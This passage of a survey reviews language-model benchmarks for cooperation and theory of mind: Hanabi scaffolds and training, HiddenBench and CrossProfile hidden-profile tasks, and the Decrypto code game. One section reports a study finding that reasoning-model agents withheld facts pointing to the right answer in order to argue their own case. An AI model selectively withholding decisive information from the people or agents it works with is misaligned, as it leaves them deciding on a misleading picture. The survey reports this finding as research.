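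Accurate deductions don't help much if a model doesn't use them. In a side experiment, Grok-3-mini played one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 with a prompt from an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, that includes computed deductions, and 15.4 with the same prompt without the deductions. With the Sherlock prompt, which includes the deductions and an instruction to use them in calculating probabilities, it averaged 16.1. These differences are small and come from a single deal, and the rise to 15.4 may be chance. But they fit the SimpleToM finding that models often have the information they need and don't use it without a reminder.

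Even with Sherlock, the best models scored several points below strong human players, so bad notes cannot explain the whole gap. Social reasoning does not explain all of the rest, because the model has other work to do. Sherlock's lists use only the clues, so the model still has to count the discards and visible cards itself, decide when to risk a life on a doubtful card, and choose which cards to protect.

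Ramesh and colleagues argue that models often fail to anticipate what their teammates will do. They tried to correct this by having five copies of a model analyze each turn in different ways and a sixth choose the move. One copy's job was to infer the teammates' intentions from their earlier moves. With this copy, two-player teams scored 23 in one game but less than 10 in a few others, which suggests that thinking more about a partner's intentions helps only when the guesses are good. The researchers dropped that copy from two-player teams.

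*LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measures both how well models play and how well they infer the reasons behind other players' actions, because a game score alone cannot separate these skills.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 in one test and 14 in another

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 6.0 for DeepSeek-R1 in two-player Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 for the same model and team size with Watson, their simplest scaffold. They suggest that SPIN-Bench underestimates language models because its procedure is unstable, and note that it does not report how many games each model played.

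DeepSeek-R1's two-player Hanabi average in SPIN-Bench may come from only three games. Every other model's Hanabi averages in the main results are multiples of 0.2, which is what five games per team size would produce. DeepSeek-R1's averages for two, three, four and five players are 6.0, 16.0, 11.3 and 13.0, and 11.3 is a possible average for three games but not for five. If the two-player average also comes from three games, they totaled only 18 points, which could be one good game and two that collapsed early. The scores for larger teams are much closer to those in the newer study, so the two studies differ mainly on two-player games.

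Formatting may have contributed too. SPIN-Bench allows ten retries after an illegal move and then counts the game as a loss. Ramesh and colleagues report that DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format, and they recommend asking again until the model gives a valid move or resuming the game from the last valid move. The wording of SPIN-Bench's prompt is a less likely cause, since Grok-3-mini scored about two points higher with it than with Watson in the side experiment.

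The two studies also differ on how models compare with people. Yao and colleagues compared their models with 54,977 human games from BoardGameGeek and found that none reached the 25th percentile of human scores. Their best model, o1 (December 2024), scored 16.4 points with two players and 14.2 with five. In the later study, which used newer models and the Sherlock scaffold, the best models scored at about the 25th percentile.

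### Playing with other partners

All these scores come from teams of identical models. To test mixed teams, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini, using the Mycroft scaffold. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. They report that including one Grok-3-mini raised the o4-mini teams' scores by about 1.7 points on average.

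Across the four team sizes, Grok-3-mini filled an average of 32% of the seats. If each seat contributed equally, it should have closed 32% of the 3.6-point gap, or about 1.2 points. The actual gain was slightly larger, so misunderstandings within the mixed teams did not cancel out the better player's contribution. Specialized programs often do much worse with unfamiliar partners because each has learned its own code. These two language models never trained together on Hanabi, and both received the same written instructions, so they had less opportunity to develop incompatible codes. The result covers only one pair of models.

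Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 with partners that behave more like people. They trained programs to imitate the players in more than 147,000 games from hanab.live, then had them practice with copies of themselves while penalizing them for drifting from human play. In two-player games, these human proxies predicted a real player's next move correctly 63% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 played 100 games with them, once with only the game state and once with a description of the H-Group conventions.

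| Team size | State only | With conventions | Human proxies with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 5.43 | 9.91 | 22.76 |
| Three players | 14.38 | 14.62 | 20.86 |

A game in which the team loses all its lives scores zero here, so these averages aren't comparable with those of Ramesh and colleagues. This rule greatly affects the two-player results, where the median was zero in both versions because DeepSeek-R1 and its partner scored nothing in more than half of their games. With the conventions, the overall mean was 9.91, so the remaining games, 49 at most, must have averaged at least 20 points. DeepSeek-R1 could evidently play very well with a human-like partner when it understood the partner's conventions, but the team usually made three mistakes and lost. The best program in the two-player test, which had learned without any human games, averaged 21.04.

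Dizdarević and colleagues say that games with real people are still needed, even with proxies. Earlier experiments with people used specialized programs. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two such programs and a group of experts played anonymously with strangers. Both programs scored higher overall than the experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours. The experts still did better when their partner was another expert, although the small number of games in each group makes this less certain.

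Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used the language model GPT-3.5 to guide the training of a smaller Hanabi program. GPT-3.5 read a written instruction about how to play and assigned a probability to each legal move, and the program learned to play well while staying close to those probabilities. People coordinated with the program much better when they knew the instruction, so a plain-English instruction can serve as a shared convention.

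Neither experiment shows how well a language model itself plays with people. Published Hanabi scores seem to cover only models up to mid-2025. Developers have since replaced those with much stronger ones, so the gap between 18 points and expert play may no longer exist.

### Training a small model on Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small non-reasoning model with about four billion parameters. Before training, it made a basic error about who could see what. At the start of a two-player game, its teammate held a yellow 1 and a white 1, both playable. Qwen rejected a clue about the 1s as redundant, on the grounds that the teammate had already seen them in its own hand, but Hanabi players cannot see their own cards. Qwen gave a clue about 3s instead, which was useless so early in the game.

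The researchers first trained a copy on games by o3 and Grok-3-mini. It learned to point out the 1s at the start and play them, but its average score with Sherlock rose only about one point from 4.8. With four or five players, it sometimes played overconfidently and lost its lives early.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good choices, worked much better. o3 had rated every legal move in about 6,000 game positions, from −1 for terrible to 1 for excellent. Qwen tried each position 16 times, and training made the attempts whose moves had above-average ratings more likely. Its score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 with Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft, both within about three points of o4-mini, a much larger reasoning model.

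With Sherlock, the trained model also beat GPT-4.1, the best non-reasoning model in the study, by 52%. This comparison overstates its advantage, since the GPT-4.1 models averaged 2.4 points more with Watson than with Sherlock. The researchers also tested Qwen on different deals from those the other models played, to avoid deals in its training data, and used only five per team size. The gains over the untrained Qwen are too large for either problem to explain.

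The training used only 160 games. The researchers also trained conventional game-playing programs from scratch on 256,000 games, and their average never rose above 6.4. But unlike those programs, Qwen began with a general grasp of language and instructions and learned from the judgments of a much stronger player.

Ramesh and colleagues then tested whether Qwen had become better at cooperation in general. In a group guessing game, ten copies of the model each choose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The copies don't know how many players there are or what the others guess. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and they have 50 rounds to reach the target. The trained model won 73.0% of 200 games, compared with 61.0% before training. When the researchers repeated the test, the figures were 71.5% and 60.5%.

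The gain of 11 or 12 points in both runs is probably real, but it may not reflect a better understanding of other players. If ten players each raise their guess by 5, the total rises by 50, so a team can improve just by making smaller corrections. The trained model also got better at answering questions about the order of events in long texts, by 1.6 points on the shortest texts and 6.4 on the longest. That test involves no teammates, which suggests that Hanabi training improved the model's ability to keep track of information, in addition to whatever it taught the model about cooperation.

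## Pooling private facts in a group: HiddenBench

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced hidden-profile tasks in 1985. Every member of a group receives the same shared facts, which favor a wrong option, and each member also receives private facts. The group can identify the right option only by pooling the private facts. Members may tell each other anything, unlike in Hanabi, but groups still fail because nobody mentions the private facts that matter.

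People are bad at pooling private facts. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 25 years of experiments. Groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones, and they found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact. Part of the reason is that more people can bring up a shared fact. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a private fact comes up 30% of the time and a fact all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

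### Three ways out of a village

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) adapted the task for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one example, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. All four know the same seven facts, and each also has one private fact.

| Facts | Who knows them |
|---|---|
| A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies | Everyone |
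| A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers | Everyone |
| A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where a school is usable but lacks privacy | Everyone |
| A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill | Everyone |
| The river is just below the bridge | Leader 1 |
| A dam upstream is about to release water | Leader 2 |
| A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | Leader 3 |
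| A massive fire blocks the supply truck | Leader 4 |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. But the river and the dam together mean the bridge will soon flood, and the truck and the fire together mean the tunnel is blocked. North Hill is correct because its driveway is still open.

No single private fact rules out a destination. Leader 1 might even think it is good news that the river is still below the bridge. To solve the problem, the leaders have to mention facts whose importance they cannot yet see, or ask what the others know.

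### Sixty-five tasks and fifteen models

The benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from experiments with people, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025) write the rest. They kept a draft only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts, but at most 20% of the time with only one agent's share of them. Of its 200 drafts, 57 passed.

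Three or four copies of a model vote, discuss the problem, and vote again. The score is the percentage of agents that choose correctly. Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the benchmark, lists 59 tasks with three options and six with four, so random guessing would score about 33%. Before discussion, the models scored only 8% to 22% because the shared facts misled them, so talking raised the average group only to about the level of guessing.

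The models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% when given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% after discussion. GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) gained nothing from discussion. The GPT-5 models reasoned well when given all the facts, but in groups they did not do much better than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. How well a model solved a problem alone did not reliably predict how well it would solve it in a group.

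Li and colleagues also gave their three handwritten tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned money for right answers. Discussion raised the groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1.

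### Locating the fault

A group can fail because nobody shares the decisive facts or because nobody uses them properly. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores on three tasks.

| Version | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds of discussion | 10.8 |
| 15 rounds (the usual version) | 23.3 |
| 20 rounds | 13.3 |
| Agents learn that their facts differ | 36.7 |
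| Agents receive an instruction to share everything | 46.7 |
| One agent in four receives an instruction to dissent | 49.2 |
| All four receive that instruction | 37.5 |
| Every agent has all the facts, no discussion | 73.3 |

More rounds of discussion did not reliably raise scores, although the differences between 10, 15 and 20 rounds are within the margin of error. Planned dissent helped some models and hurt others. A single dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's score but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. GPT-5 mini scored zero without dissenters and 36.1% when half the group dissented.

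Larger groups gained less from discussion. The improvement fell from 35 percentage points with three agents to less than one with seven, though it was higher with six agents than with five. The tests with five, six and seven agents used only five tasks each. The tasks also differ in difficulty because GPT-4.1 had to make every agent's private fact necessary, so a group of seven has to collect seven facts. The result therefore doesn't show that adding agents to the same task makes a group worse.

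The clearest results come from a second set of experiments on 18 tasks. In one version, each agent's first message automatically included everything it knew. In another, an extra agent acted as a secretary and summarized after each round what the others had disclosed. The third version had two stages. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and voted.

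| Version | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 | 4.3 |
| With a secretary | 24.1 | 71.3 | not tested |
| Two stages | 80.0 | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6 | 98.2 | not tested |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models can combine facts but do not bring them up, because they fail to consider what others might know and have not said. In the weaker groups, agents agreed on East Town before sharing their private facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents told each other when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

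The evidence for GPT-4.1 fits this explanation well. Gemini 2.5 Flash's result is harder to explain, because the secretary added no facts of its own and still raised the score by 54 points, about as much as the two-stage discussion did. Either the agents had already disclosed many of the facts and then overlooked them, in which case failing to share was not this model's only problem, or seeing a summary prompted them to disclose more.

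The two-stage discussion also comes close to forcing agents to disclose their private facts. HiddenBench has about four shared facts per task, so an agent usually holds about five facts, including its private one. If it shares one or two facts in each of the two rounds, it will state two to four of them.

### An impossible baseline

The ordinary scores on the 18 tasks are suspiciously low. They include the three handwritten tasks, on which Flash-Lite apparently scored 66.7% in the dissent experiment when nobody dissented. Even if it had failed the other 15, it should have averaged 11.1%, but it averaged 4.3%. Flash scored 88.9% on the three tasks, which leaves an average of only 3% for the other 15, even though Li and colleagues drew those 15 at random from a benchmark on which Flash averaged 55%.

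The experiments must therefore have differed in something besides the tasks, perhaps the number of rounds or the wording of the prompt. This makes the gains from the remedies look larger than they probably are. GPT-4.1's published results by group size imply an average of about 34% on the full benchmark, so a fairer estimate of the gain from forced disclosure is perhaps 60 points rather than 89, though that is still a very large effect.

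If people and models were given the same three tasks, Flash's groups, at 88.9%, did more than twice as well as human groups and also beat people who had all the facts. The benchmark's average alone would not suggest this.

### What the agents were never told

HiddenBench's standard prompt lists an agent's facts without indicating that the other agents have different ones. An agent that assumes everyone has read the same list has no reason to repeat it. The prompt also limits replies to one or two sentences, which conflicts with the instruction to share everything. Each leader in the evacuation task, for example, has eight facts to fit into two sentences.

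Li and colleagues deliberately didn't warn the models that they held different facts, because people in real organizations often don't know that a colleague lacks a fact. A good team member might suspect this and ask. But the low scores measure whether a model looks for hidden differences unprompted, and are weaker evidence of how it would behave once it knew about them. Hanabi players, by comparison, know from the rules that they can't see their own cards.

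The choice of tasks also guaranteed part of the result. Li and colleagues kept only tasks where GPT-4.1 did poorly alone with partial information and well with all of it, so it was certain to show that pattern. Forced disclosure gives every agent nearly the same information as the full-information condition, so a high score there was likely too. But they did not select tasks based on what happened during discussion, so the agents' failure to share information is a real finding.

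### Newer models

Groups of newer models can still fail under similar conditions. Imel and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026), with its reasoning mode off, in two rounds of discussion using HiddenBench's prompts. The group's majority vote was right 24.6% of the time, while a single copy with all the facts was right 89.7% of the time. A fresh copy that read the entire discussion was right 25.6% of the time, less often than one that read only the question and the options (35.9%).

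The agents stated only 1.7% of the private facts in full. They probably shared more than that, because the program that checked for the facts looked for the original wording and could miss a paraphrase. Telling Llama 3.1 8B (2024) agents to state evidence before recommending an option made a copy of the model that read their discussion about 31 points more accurate. The same instruction made no detectable difference with Qwen2.5 7B (2024).

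Results look much better when agents know that their information differs. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) told each agent that it held a private fact and that the answer might depend on facts it didn't have. In each of three rounds, the agent could also choose one of its private facts to show the group. The nine models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, improved greatly on HiddenBench through discussion. The option to share probably helped as much as the warning, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

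Consilience, the system that Babu and colleagues built, adds a program that directs the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each option. The program uses these reports and the transcript to estimate how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether they are agreeing too early. It then chooses one of four steps:

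- ask an agent to challenge the leading option
- ask the agent who disagrees most to explain why
- ask the agent who has spoken least for a new fact
- ask that agent for brief evidence for or against an option

A statistical check tries the chosen step and the alternatives, each on a copy of the discussion, and replaces the chosen step if it does much worse than the best one. The simplest version, which chooses steps by fixed rules, averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) went from 43.1% to 100%, and scored 95.4% as a single agent with all the facts.

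It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the program's choices. Consilience's prompts label private facts as visible only to that agent and include an instruction to share relevant evidence, whereas the turn-taking scores appear to come from HiddenBench's original procedure. When Babu and colleagues removed one step at a time, average accuracy fell by at most 4.6 points from 88.1%. Choosing speakers by Consilience's rules was slightly better than having agents take turns on one measure and slightly worse on another. Turn-taking with Consilience's prompts might therefore achieve much of the improvement with far less computation.

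### When agents keep quiet about disagreeing

Mansuri and colleagues also studied what happens when an agent thinks the majority is wrong. Let c be the probability that such an agent publicly goes along with the majority, and a the probability that it then adopts the majority's answer itself. If it speaks up instead, the discussion that follows converts others to the right answer at a net rate of γ. When nearly everyone is wrong, the number of agents with the right answer changes in each round by a factor of

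1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The correct minority grows if this factor is above 1, which requires c < γ / (γ + a). If a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the group can recover as long as dissenters stay quiet less than 55% of the time. If agents are harder to win over, with a = 0.2, the limit rises to 75%.

The formula leaves out new facts, which are the main way to solve a hidden profile, so it underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start, as Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge. But it does predict which groups gain more from discussion. Discussion helped less when a group was further above its limit, both on HiddenBench and on the researchers' own hiring task. When they forced agents always to state the majority's answer, the gain nearly disappeared.

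Reasoning made groups worse at the hiring task. The researchers compared six models with reasoning on and off (or reduced, for Gemini 3.8 Flash), and groups of all six gained less from discussion with full reasoning on. Reasoning models tended to share facts that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right answer, though they made better use of the facts that were shared. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model from 2024, shared more of the decisive evidence but used it less well.

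This fault differs from the one Li and colleagues describe, because these agents knew that others lacked their facts and still chose to argue a case. The format somewhat encouraged this, since agents could reveal only one finding per round and had to publish a recommendation at the same time.

### Private does not mean useful

Every HiddenBench task rewards attention to private facts. Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly 91% of the time when Imel and colleagues gave it only the private facts, and 6% of the time when they gave it only the shared facts. A group could therefore do well by following the rule "trust whatever only one person knows", without understanding anyone's beliefs.

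Prioritizing the rarest facts fails when the private facts are the misleading ones. Imel and colleagues built a second test, CrossProfile, in which the same sentences can be shared or private. In one task, a hospital chooses a scanner supplier. One company has passed every safety inspection, which favors it, but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Either fact can go to everyone or to one person. Across all arrangements, Qwen2.5 7B chose the right answer 64.0% of the time with a summary that prioritized the rarest facts and 64.5% with a random selection. When the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones private, accuracy with the rarest-first summary fell to between 18% and 40% across the models.

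The test also found a fault that remains even when all the facts are shared. In the classic arrangement, with useful facts private and misleading ones shared, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 72.8% when it was given every fact with a label showing who had stated it, and 97.2% without the labels. The model gave extra weight to facts that several agents had repeated, although the agents had all received them from the same source. People may have a similar difficulty. Imel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alsobay and colleagues (2025) in which a language model acting as facilitator got human groups to share more information, but their decisions did not improve.

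Agents can also lose information by sharing probabilities instead of the facts behind them. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of an order for one of two equally common connectors. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each can truthfully report a 50% chance that they match, but combining those reports doesn't show whether they do. In a test with several such product details, Qwen3.5 27B judged 44 of 60 orders correctly when it combined the agents' probabilities and all 60 when it received the details themselves. The village leaders face the same problem if they exchange recommendations instead of facts.

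### Discussion can also correct mistakes

HiddenBench compares a group whose members each have some of the facts with a single agent that has all of them, so it does not measure what discussion contributes when everyone has all the facts. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison for that case. Its 180 problems involve designing a menu or assigning tasks to a team, and a program can calculate the best solution. The table shows the average reward on the task-assignment problems, as a percentage of the best possible reward, when agents had no mathematical tools.

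| Model | One agent, all facts | Group, all facts | Group, divided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 91.7 | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 79.8 | 87.8 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4.7 (2025) | 58.5 | 79.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | 40.5 | 55.0 | 49.7 |

Every model did better in a group whose members all had the facts than it did alone, apparently because the members caught errors in each other's proposals. Dividing the facts among the members then lowered scores by 5 to 34 points. For GLM-4.7 the two effects nearly canceled out, so a reader who compared only the first and last columns would miss both.

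The drop in score from dividing the facts also depends on the kind of information. On menu problems where the facts were numbers, GPT-5.1 scored 95.6 when the facts were divided among a group and 96.7 when a single agent had them all. When the guests' tastes were given as partial descriptions in words, the scores were 56.0 and 90.7. All the models ran without their internal reasoning modes, and the groups had at most six rounds.

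A group can also reach the right answer without pooling its facts well. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Answers, Wrong States* by asking groups to reconstruct the full set of facts as well as answer a question. Dividing reliable facts among the agents reduced the quality of the reconstruction by about 34%, but accuracy on the question fell by only 7% in one setting and 12% in another. In a harder version, where one agent had false information, GPT-5 (August 2025) answered 86.2% of one set of medical questions correctly but scored only 33.2% on reconstruction. HiddenBench largely avoids this problem because its tasks should need every private fact. In ordinary work, though, a group may answer one question correctly while missing a fact that it needs only for the next.

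## Hinting past an eavesdropper: Decrypto

Unlike agents in HiddenBench, which rarely lose anything by sharing what they know, a team in Decrypto can also lose by being too clear, because an opponent hears every message.

Decrypto is a commercial board game about secret codes. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted it for three players, whom they call Alice, Bob and Eve. They chose a word game because language models are good at associating words. It doesn't require arithmetic, reading long texts or tracking objects between rooms, so a model's poor play is less likely to be due to weakness in those skills.

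### One turn of the game

Alice and Bob are teammates who share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same for the whole game. Eve, their opponent, does not know the keywords. On each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three different digits and gives one public hint for each digit, in order. Bob and Eve separately guess the code, and then everyone learns the code and both guesses.

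In the paper's example, the code is 2-3-4 and Alice's hints are "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". This is the third turn, so all three players have already seen some hints:

| Number | Keyword (Eve cannot see it) | Earlier hints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | star | sun, fame |
| 2 | jazz | tempo |
| 3 | thunder | lightning |
| 4 | plane | wing, turbulence |

Bob matches the hints to jazz, thunder and plane, and guesses 2-3-4. Eve has to work from the last column. She correctly puts "Zeus" with "lightning" and "takeoff" with "wing" and "turbulence", but she puts "bass" under 1 instead of 2 and guesses 1-3-4. When she learns the code, she can add "bass" to "tempo" and will probably recognize the next hint about music.

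A wrong guess by Bob is a miscommunication, and a right guess by Eve is an interception. Eve wins as soon as there are two miscommunications or two interceptions. Alice and Bob win if neither happens within eight turns. Hints must refer to the meaning of a keyword, not its spelling or sound, and must rely on public knowledge.

On the next turn the hints are "two", "clone" and "AC/DC", and the code is 4-1-3. "Two" points to "plane" because a geometric plane has two dimensions. "Clone" points to "star" because GitHub users can clone or star a software project. "AC/DC" points to "thunder" because the band recorded the song "Thunderstruck". Eve would probably put a rock band under number 2, with "tempo" and "bass". Bob might be tempted to do the same, but he can reason that Alice is unlikely to give another musical hint for "jazz" when Eve has already seen two. This is second-order reasoning,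 because it concerns what Alice believes about Eve.

### A speaker with two listeners

Lupu and colleagues describe Alice with a version of the rational speech act model in which each listener has a term. Here m is the code and u is the set of hints:

Alice(u | m) ∝ exp(λ × U(u, m))

U(u, m) = β × log Literal(m | u) + ε × log(1 − Eve(m | u))

Literal(m | u) is the probability that a literal listener who knows the keywords works out the code, and Eve(m | u) is the probability that Eve does. The number λ plays the same role as α in the basic model. The weights β and ε, each between 0 and 1, set how much a miscommunication or an interception would matter on this turn. If Eve has not intercepted anything by the eighth turn, one interception cannot make Alice and Bob lose, so ε is 0 and Alice can give obvious hints.

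When λ, β and ε are all 1, exp(U) equals Literal × (1 − Eve). If the two listeners guess independently, this is the probability that the literal listener is right and Eve is wrong. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Alice's hints | Literal listener right | Eve right | Listener right, Eve wrong | Chance that Alice picks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 18% |
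| Subtle | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 57% |
| Obscure | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 26% |

Bob reasons backwards from Alice's choice. If every unused code is equally likely, then

Bob(m | u) ∝ Literal(m | u)^(λβ) × (1 − Eve(m | u))^(λε)

Suppose the hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". They fit both 1-3-4, because stars run on nuclear fusion, and 2-3-4, because jazz fusion is a kind of music. A literal listener gives each code a probability of 1/2. Suppose also that Bob thinks Eve would guess 1-3-4 with probability 0.6 and 2-3-4 with probability 0.2. With all the weights at 1, the two codes score 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so Bob should favor jazz by two to one. If Alice had meant star, she would probably have avoided a hint that Eve could easily connect to it. Whenever ε is above zero, Bob needs some idea of what Alice expects Eve to guess.

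### Word lists against language models

For comparison, the researchers wrote simple programs that have no representation of anyone's beliefs. The programs use GloVe and Word2Vec, two collections of word embeddings from the early 2010s. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. As Alice, a program picks each hint at random from the 16 nouns closest to the keyword, skipping any that are closer to another keyword. As Bob, it matches each hint to the closest keyword. As Eve, it matches each hint to the number whose earlier hints have the closest average embedding.

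The table shows the average number of turns, out of eight, that each team survived against each of three eavesdroppers. Both members of each team used the same model or embeddings. Each average covers 96 games.

| Alice and Bob | Eve: Llama 3.1 70B | Eve: GPT-4o | Eve: GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 6.03 | 4.66 | 4.59 |
| GloVe | 5.38 | 4.92 | 4.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 3.80 | 3.46 | 4.25 |
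| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 4.01 | 3.40 | 4.39 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.15 | 3.59 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | 4.33 | 3.94 | 4.62 |

The embedding programs survived longer than the language models when the eavesdropper was a language model. Lupu and colleagues write that the programs did better "across the board", but the last column shows that the language models lasted about as long against an eavesdropper that used GloVe. The programs' advantage therefore seems to come partly from hints that are hard for language models to match to the hidden keywords.

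Language models nearly always lost by interception. GPT-4o's team lost this way in 96% of its games against Llama 3.1 70B and in every game against another GPT-4o. Teammates seldom misunderstood each other. When Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o or the DeepSeek model played Bob, at most 4% of games ended in miscommunication, whichever language model gave the hints. Mixed teams of language models did about as well as teams made up of copies of the same model.

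The hints were too obvious. In one game, Llama 3.1 8B had already hinted at "horse" with "steed", "charger" and "mount". When it had to hint at "horse" again, with one interception against it, it chose "beast". For "house" it had used "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence", and now added "shelter". A sample game that illustrates the interface for human players has much better hints. For the keywords "issue", "device" and "condition", Alice gives "github", "xbox" and "shampoo". Bob gets all three and Eve misses one. Rewording the instructions did not help the models much. The researchers tried 625 combinations of prompts with each of two Llama models, and model size mattered far more than wording.

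The embedding programs had the opposite problem with unfamiliar partners. When one of them gave hints to a language model, between 34% and 67% of games ended in miscommunication. Two programs with different embeddings also fail if Alice picks from a longer list of words. For example, the 50th closest word to "fire" in GloVe is "oil", which is not among the closest 1,000 in Word2Vec. Like Hanabi programs that train with their own copies, programs with the same embedding do well together because they share a private code.

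### Ten human games, replayed

Pairs of people played ten games with Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. Lupu and colleagues then replayed the games using the same human hints, with a model as Bob. A game stops at the second miscommunication, so the total over ten games cannot exceed 20. This limit hides how badly the weakest players did, so the last column gives miscommunications per turn.

| Bob | Miscommunications | Average turns | Wrong guesses per turn |
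|---|---|---|---|
| Human (original games) | 11 | 6.9 | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (2025) | 12.7 | 6.6 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 5.2 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 18.7 | 5.5 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 4.7 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19.7 | 4.4 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 3.0 | 67% |
| ExploreToM-8B (2024) | 20 | 2.5 | 79% |
| Word2Vec | 20 | 2.7 | 74% |

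Claude came close to the human players. The other models did much worse, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had hardly ever misunderstood another language model. Models usually give each other near-synonyms as hints, whereas people hint through songs, brands and shared experiences.

The human Bobs had an advantage in this comparison. Alice wrote her hints for a particular person in the same room, and she could adjust later hints after seeing what that person had misunderstood. A model in a replay received hints meant for somebody else. Ten games is also a very small sample, and the researchers do not claim that their players are typical. The replays also cannot show how well a person would understand a model's hints.

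Models did better at eavesdropping on people. DeepSeek-R1 made 15 interceptions in the ten games and Claude made 14, compared with 10 for GPT-4o and 8.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. Against either of the two best eavesdroppers, the human teams would have won 20% of the games according to the paper's results table, although its text gives 33% for the strongest eavesdroppers. Small differences here mean little, because Llama had made 12 interceptions in the original games. That count may include some made after a game was officially lost, since the researchers let people play on.

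ExploreToM-8B is the copy of Llama 3.1 8B that Sclar and colleagues trained on belief stories, with questions such as who saw an apple move. That training did not help it in Decrypto. As Bob, it had the maximum of 20 miscommunications, the same as the untrained model, and its games were half a turn shorter, so there is no sign that the training made it better at working out what a partner meant. As Eve, it averaged 4.0 interceptions, compared with 6.3 for the untrained model, but the difference is within the margin of error, so the training may not have made it a worse eavesdropper.

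### What Eve used to think

The researchers also built two psychology experiments into the game. The first adapts the Smarties task, in which a child finds pencils in a sweets box and then has to say what they, or another child, expected to find before opening it. In Decrypto, the record of hints takes the place of the box and the keywords take the place of the pencils. On every turn after the first, the researchers gave Eve three separate prompts:

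- Prompt A: predict the four keywords.
- Prompt B: here are the real keywords. What did you think they were before you saw them?
- Prompt C: here are the real keywords. What would a second interceptor, who has not seen them, think they are?

The tests covered only turns on which Eve's answer to prompt A was wrong. To pass the weak version, her answer to B or C only has to differ from the real keywords, while the strong version requires it to match her answer to A. Suppose the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane, and Eve first predicts "sun, music, storm, aircraft". If she later says she predicted "sun, music, storm, flight", she passes the weak version but fails the strong one.

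Most of the five models did well on the weak version, with Llama 3.1 70B slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). On the strong version, no model scored above 10%.

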